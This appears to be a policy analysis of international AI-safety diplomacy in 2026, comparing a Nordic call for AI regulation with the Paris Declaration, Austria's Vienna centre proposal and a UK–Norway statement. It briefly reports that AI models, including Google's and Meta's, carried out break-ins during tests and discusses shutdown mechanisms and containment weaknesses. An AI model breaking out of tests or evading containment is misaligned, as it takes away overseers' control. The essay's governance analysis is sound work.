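Torgeir Micaelsen, Norway's digitalisation minister, had already made the government's case on launch day. He said governments had to use every diplomatic means. According to Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen's report, he argued that there is no other solution when a few companies in a few countries lead the research and the technology has global consequences. He called AI a fantastic technology that needs stronger regulation.

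Goodwin and Micaelsen both start from the fact that Norway cannot give orders to the most advanced developers. Goodwin concludes that a Norwegian signature is worth little, while Micaelsen concludes that Norway has to work through other governments. Both can be right, because diplomacy may be Norway's best option even if it is not a very good one.

Micaelsen's claim that there is no other solution is a little too strong. Governments can require safety tests before a company sells a model in their market, and the EU's AI Act already places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models sold there. But market rules have less effect on a model that a company is still testing or using internally in California. The summer's break-ins happened during tests, so Norway would have needed help from the American authorities, or the companies' consent, to prevent them.

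### Which objections concern the text

Langford objects to the Call's text and the kind of document it is. It would contain no obligation or sanction even if the United States and China signed it. His phrase about a promise to make rules slightly overstates what the leaders offered, since they promised no rules of their own.

The leaders could meet this objection without any new signatories. They could name a date by which their own countries would require testing, say which incidents they would report to one another, or pay for the evaluation they want all regions to have. Including such commitments in the statement would probably have lost them some signatories and taken more than a week of work.

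Goodwin's main objection is about the states that did not sign. Even if the 20 countries had written a binding treaty with heavy fines, they could have enforced it only against their own developers and in their own markets. An American company would still have decided what to research at home, under American law. According to NRK's summary, Støre also acknowledged that the United States and China must be involved for international control to succeed.

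His concession does not answer Langford. Bringing in the two largest AI powers would probably have made a binding text harder to agree on, because Washington had just rejected global regulation. A government that wanted both wide membership and firm rules would have had to choose which to pursue first. Støre and Stubb started with membership but did not get the two states they most needed.

The complaint about innovation does not address the Call's wording or its list of signatories. The Call is also weak evidence about European habits, since nine of the 20 launch countries are either Türkiye or outside Europe. Testing a few very powerful models would not stop Norway from supporting new companies. But Goodwin has a point about influence. If a leading developer had its headquarters in Oslo or Berlin, a European government could inspect it under its own laws. Europe's best-known developer,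 the French company Mistral, is still a fraction of the size of the American giants, as a caption in Eriksen's article notes.

### Carney's and Burnham's plans

The Call's request for an institution overlaps with Carney's proposal for a global "technology stability" body. He was already comparing an AI standards forum to the Financial Stability Board in June, which suggests that he brought a parallel project of his own rather than developing one in response to Støre's text message.

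The comparison with the Financial Stability Board gives some idea of how such a body might work. The board has no founding treaty and cannot fine anyone. Finance ministries, central banks and regulators agree on standards there, apply them through national rules and review one another's progress. The United States and China are both members.

An AI body on that model could set standards, the first task the Call lists for an institution, and carry out mild verification through mutual reviews. It would be quite different from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Støre's example. Carney's model would be easier for reluctant governments to accept because it leaves enforcement to them, but for the same reason it would do little about a government that did not want to enforce the standards.

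Carney returned to the subject in November, around the summit of the Asia-Pacific forum APEC, which China was hosting. Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026) reports that he cited risks to the economy, democracy and human dignity as well as biological hazards. This list is wider than the Call's, which is about safety and security. The warning shows that Carney remained interested after September, but it is not evidence that the Call had changed his mind, since he held similar views before it.

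Stanciuc reported that Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, was aiming to go beyond a joint statement and broker a global agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. Stanciuc did not suggest that Burnham was responding to the Call.

The G20 would largely solve the membership problem, because the Call's main absentees all belong to it. But Norway and Finland are not members in their own right, so they would need an invitation or others to speak for them. The G20 also works by consensus, so Washington and Beijing could each in effect veto the wording, which makes a strong agreement unlikely. Burnham has stated an aim for the G20, but there is no published text yet to compare with the Call's requests.

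### The scientists' appeal and the plan for Vienna

On 13 October, The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists* (2026) reported that the two AI pioneers had joined 400 colleagues in also calling for a global body to oversee AI. The article links their appeal to growing concern over cyberattacks and to weaknesses in how companies test and contain their models. The Call raised the same concerns, but the scientists made a firmer request.

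On 28 October Christian Stocker, the Austrian chancellor, suggested a centre for AI in Vienna under the United Nations. Hinton, who won the Nobel Prize in Physics, supported the idea on the grounds that AI is developing faster than people's ability to control it and that no country can manage the risks alone, according to News.at's *Warum ausgerechnet KI-Pionier Geoffrey Hinton Österreichs Plan für Wien unterstützt* (2026). The Call contains nearly the same warning about the pace of development.

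Vienna is a natural place to propose because the IAEA and the organisation that monitors the ban on nuclear tests both have their headquarters there. Officials in the city have decades of experience with the kind of technical verification that Støre had in mind.

But the Austrian government was not proposing an IAEA for AI. Alexander Pröll, the state secretary responsible for digital policy, presented the plan on 19 November as one part of a national AI agenda. The centre would do three things, according to APA-OTS:

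- bring together independent scientific findings
- let international experts examine what powerful AI systems can do
- help states find a common basis for responsible decisions

Pröll said the plan was expressly not about new bans or regulation, but Vindobona's *Austria and AI Governance* (2026) had reported on 2 November that the government wanted to make Vienna a global hub for AI regulation and security research. Either the journalists had read too much into the plan or the government had softened it, perhaps to avoid an early refusal from Washington.

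The Vienna centre would have a firmer connection to the UN than the institution in the Call, but weaker powers. Its experts could supply some of the evidence needed for verification, and governments could meet there. Pröll mentioned no power to set standards and no capability thresholds that would trigger a meeting. The first of the three tasks also overlaps with the work of the UN's existing scientific panel on AI, so the Austrians would need to explain why governments should pay for both.

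The Austrian government had already raised the proposal internationally, and it had a host city and a famous supporter for the centre. In mid-November, however, the foreign ministry and its partners were still working out the centre's tasks, funding and legal basis.

Süleyman Zorba, the digital policy spokesman of the opposition Greens, liked the idea of Vienna as a place for international cooperation but thought the government should meet its existing obligations first. In APA-OTS's *Zorba/Grüne zu Stocker* (2026), he complained that Austria was more than a year late in setting up the supervision that the EU's AI Act requires. This is a useful objection to international AI initiatives in general. A government without a working supervisory authority can host a conference on evaluation, but it has few people who could check a model or act on an incident report.

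### The Paris Declaration

The follow-up most clearly connected to the Call came from Paris. On Monday 9 November, seven weeks after the launch, governments and companies signed a declaration on AI safety and security under Macron's leadership. Some coverage calls it the "Paris Call", which makes it easy to confuse with the statement by Stubb and Støre.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) names the Call as one of five earlier efforts that "laid the groundwork for concrete cooperation". The other four are the Hiroshima process, the safety commitments that companies made at the Seoul AI summit, the G7 meeting on AI at Évian and the Security Council meeting of 23 September. This documents a link between the Call and the declaration but does not show that one caused the other. France had organised two of the other four events and would probably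 have continued without a Nordic appeal.

#### Who signed in Paris

The list of signatories grew from six countries to nine overnight. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), from 9 November, lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch list from the following morning adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. According to the Canadian page, the declaration remained open to new endorsements.

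Five of the nine had signed the Call at launch. The declaration added France, Britain and Japan, three of the G7 members missing from the launch list. France and Britain are also permanent members of the Security Council. But Germany, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and ten other launch countries are on neither Paris list, and neither is the European Commission. Sierra Leone is the only African country. The United States and China are again absent.

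Both lists name countries rather than individual leaders, so they do not show whether Stubb or Orpo signed for Finland. The two governments behind the Call signed a second, more detailed text within two months.

The bigger change was that companies signed too. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mistral and four other developers are on both lists. The Canadian list also includes the Japanese company Sakana AI and four civil society groups, among them Bengio's organisation LawZero. Google, Meta and Musk's SpaceXAI are on neither list. Google and Meta had both confirmed break-ins by their models during tests.

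These governments obtained signatures from several American companies without the American government taking part, which partly answers Goodwin. Those signatures might steer the companies in a way that Støre's cannot. The companies can still withdraw or interpret their promises narrowly, and the governments that signed with them have limited means to object.

#### How the two texts compare

| Subject | The Call | The Paris Declaration |
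|---|---|---|
| Testing | Mandatory before release, under the companies' safety protocols | Compliance with safety standards throughout a model's life, with no specific demand for tests before release |
| Outside evaluators | Enough access to assess risks | Developers support evaluation where "appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Stopping a model | No provision | Developers commit to shutdown mechanisms, also for training and internal use |
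| Serious incidents | Governments share reports | A commitment to share information, and interest in exploring a cooperation mechanism |
| Help for other countries | Access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation | More comparable evaluation methods and a public repository of results and tools |
| International institution | UN members explore creating one | No provision |

The Paris text is better suited to the summer's incidents. It covers a model's whole life cycle, including the period when only the company uses it, and the developers promise to be able to shut the model down. In September, Støre had wanted such a power to stop dangerous developments, and his government got a version of it in Paris.

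National authorities would also oversee safety standards, which is firmer than the Call's request that companies write their own protocols. But the authorities must first establish or recognise standards, and the declaration does not say when they will. For American companies, the home authority would presumably answer to Trump.

The declaration is weaker on outside evaluation. It qualifies developers' support twice, with "where appropriate" and then with "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets evaluators in could sign without changing anything, and one that wanted to refuse could argue that access was not appropriate. The Call's wording, "sufficient access to assess risks", at least states what the access is for, so one can judge whether it is enough.

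The declaration also covers matters the Call leaves out. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, including company employees, to report serious risks without fear of retaliation. They recognise a need for clear legal responsibility if AI causes large-scale damage, including across borders. Developers acknowledge the danger that users may remove safeguards from models whose files are publicly available. The promise to whistleblowers may matter most in practice, because much of what governments knew in September had come from people inside the companies.

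The text no longer included the institution. The signatories agreed to look at existing networks and possible cooperation on incidents, but they did not mention a UN body or a meeting of states when models cross capability thresholds. One might have expected a group that included France and Britain to keep the idea, since the French foreign minister had asked the Security Council for a global mechanism in September. The signatories gave no reason in the text, but perhaps the companies preferred to leave it out, or the organisers thought that a UN body was a separate negotiation.

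The Dutch and Canadian versions also differ on verification. In the Dutch version, the signatories agree on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version of the sentence ends with risk management, though both pages give 9 November as the date of signing. Either Canada posted an earlier draft or somebody added the word afterwards. The difference matters because verification was one of the three tasks the Call had proposed giving to an institution.

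Stanciuc (2026) reported on 10 November, in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, that the French group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth. Langford had made much the same criticism of the Call. The declaration's promises are more specific than the Call's, and the companies made some of them directly, but it names no penalty for breaking them.

### The UK–Norway statement and Norway's own strategy

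On 12 November, three days after Paris, Micaelsen and the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, signed a joint statement of intent in Oslo on the margins of a conference, the Atlantic Futures Forum. The text the Cabinet Office published does not mention the Call. It presents the cooperation as an extension of a strategic partnership that Støre agreed with Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer, in December 2024.

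Much of the statement is about industry and defence. The ministers want to explore hosting computing capacity, using new AI hardware, and developing and testing military AI together. The Call covers none of this. Like the Call, the statement creates no legal obligations, and any cooperation depends on available resources.

The part closest to the Call concerns testing. Britain's AI Security Institute and its Norwegian counterpart, AI Norway, are to share good practice in evaluating models and knowledge of what advanced systems can do. The two countries' cyber security agencies would also take part. The British institute is one of the few government bodies with real experience of testing frontier models, so Norway could gain some of the expertise that the Call says every region should have. For a country without a frontier developer, this cooperation may be more useful than another declaration.

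The ministers also want to make different countries' AI rules more compatible and to find ways for "UK and Norwegian initiatives" to strengthen international cooperation. That phrase could cover both the Call and Burnham's plans for the G20. The ministers listed things to explore but did not propose an institution.

Urke (2026) reported in *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* on 12 October that the Norwegian government was also preparing a new strategy for AI safety, while researchers warned of cyberattacks and biological threats. The headline includes a remark that it is hard to know how much to regulate a technology. The strategy would give Støre a chance to answer Langford at home, because the government could decide without waiting for Washington, Beijing or the UN which tests Norway will require and who will carry them out.
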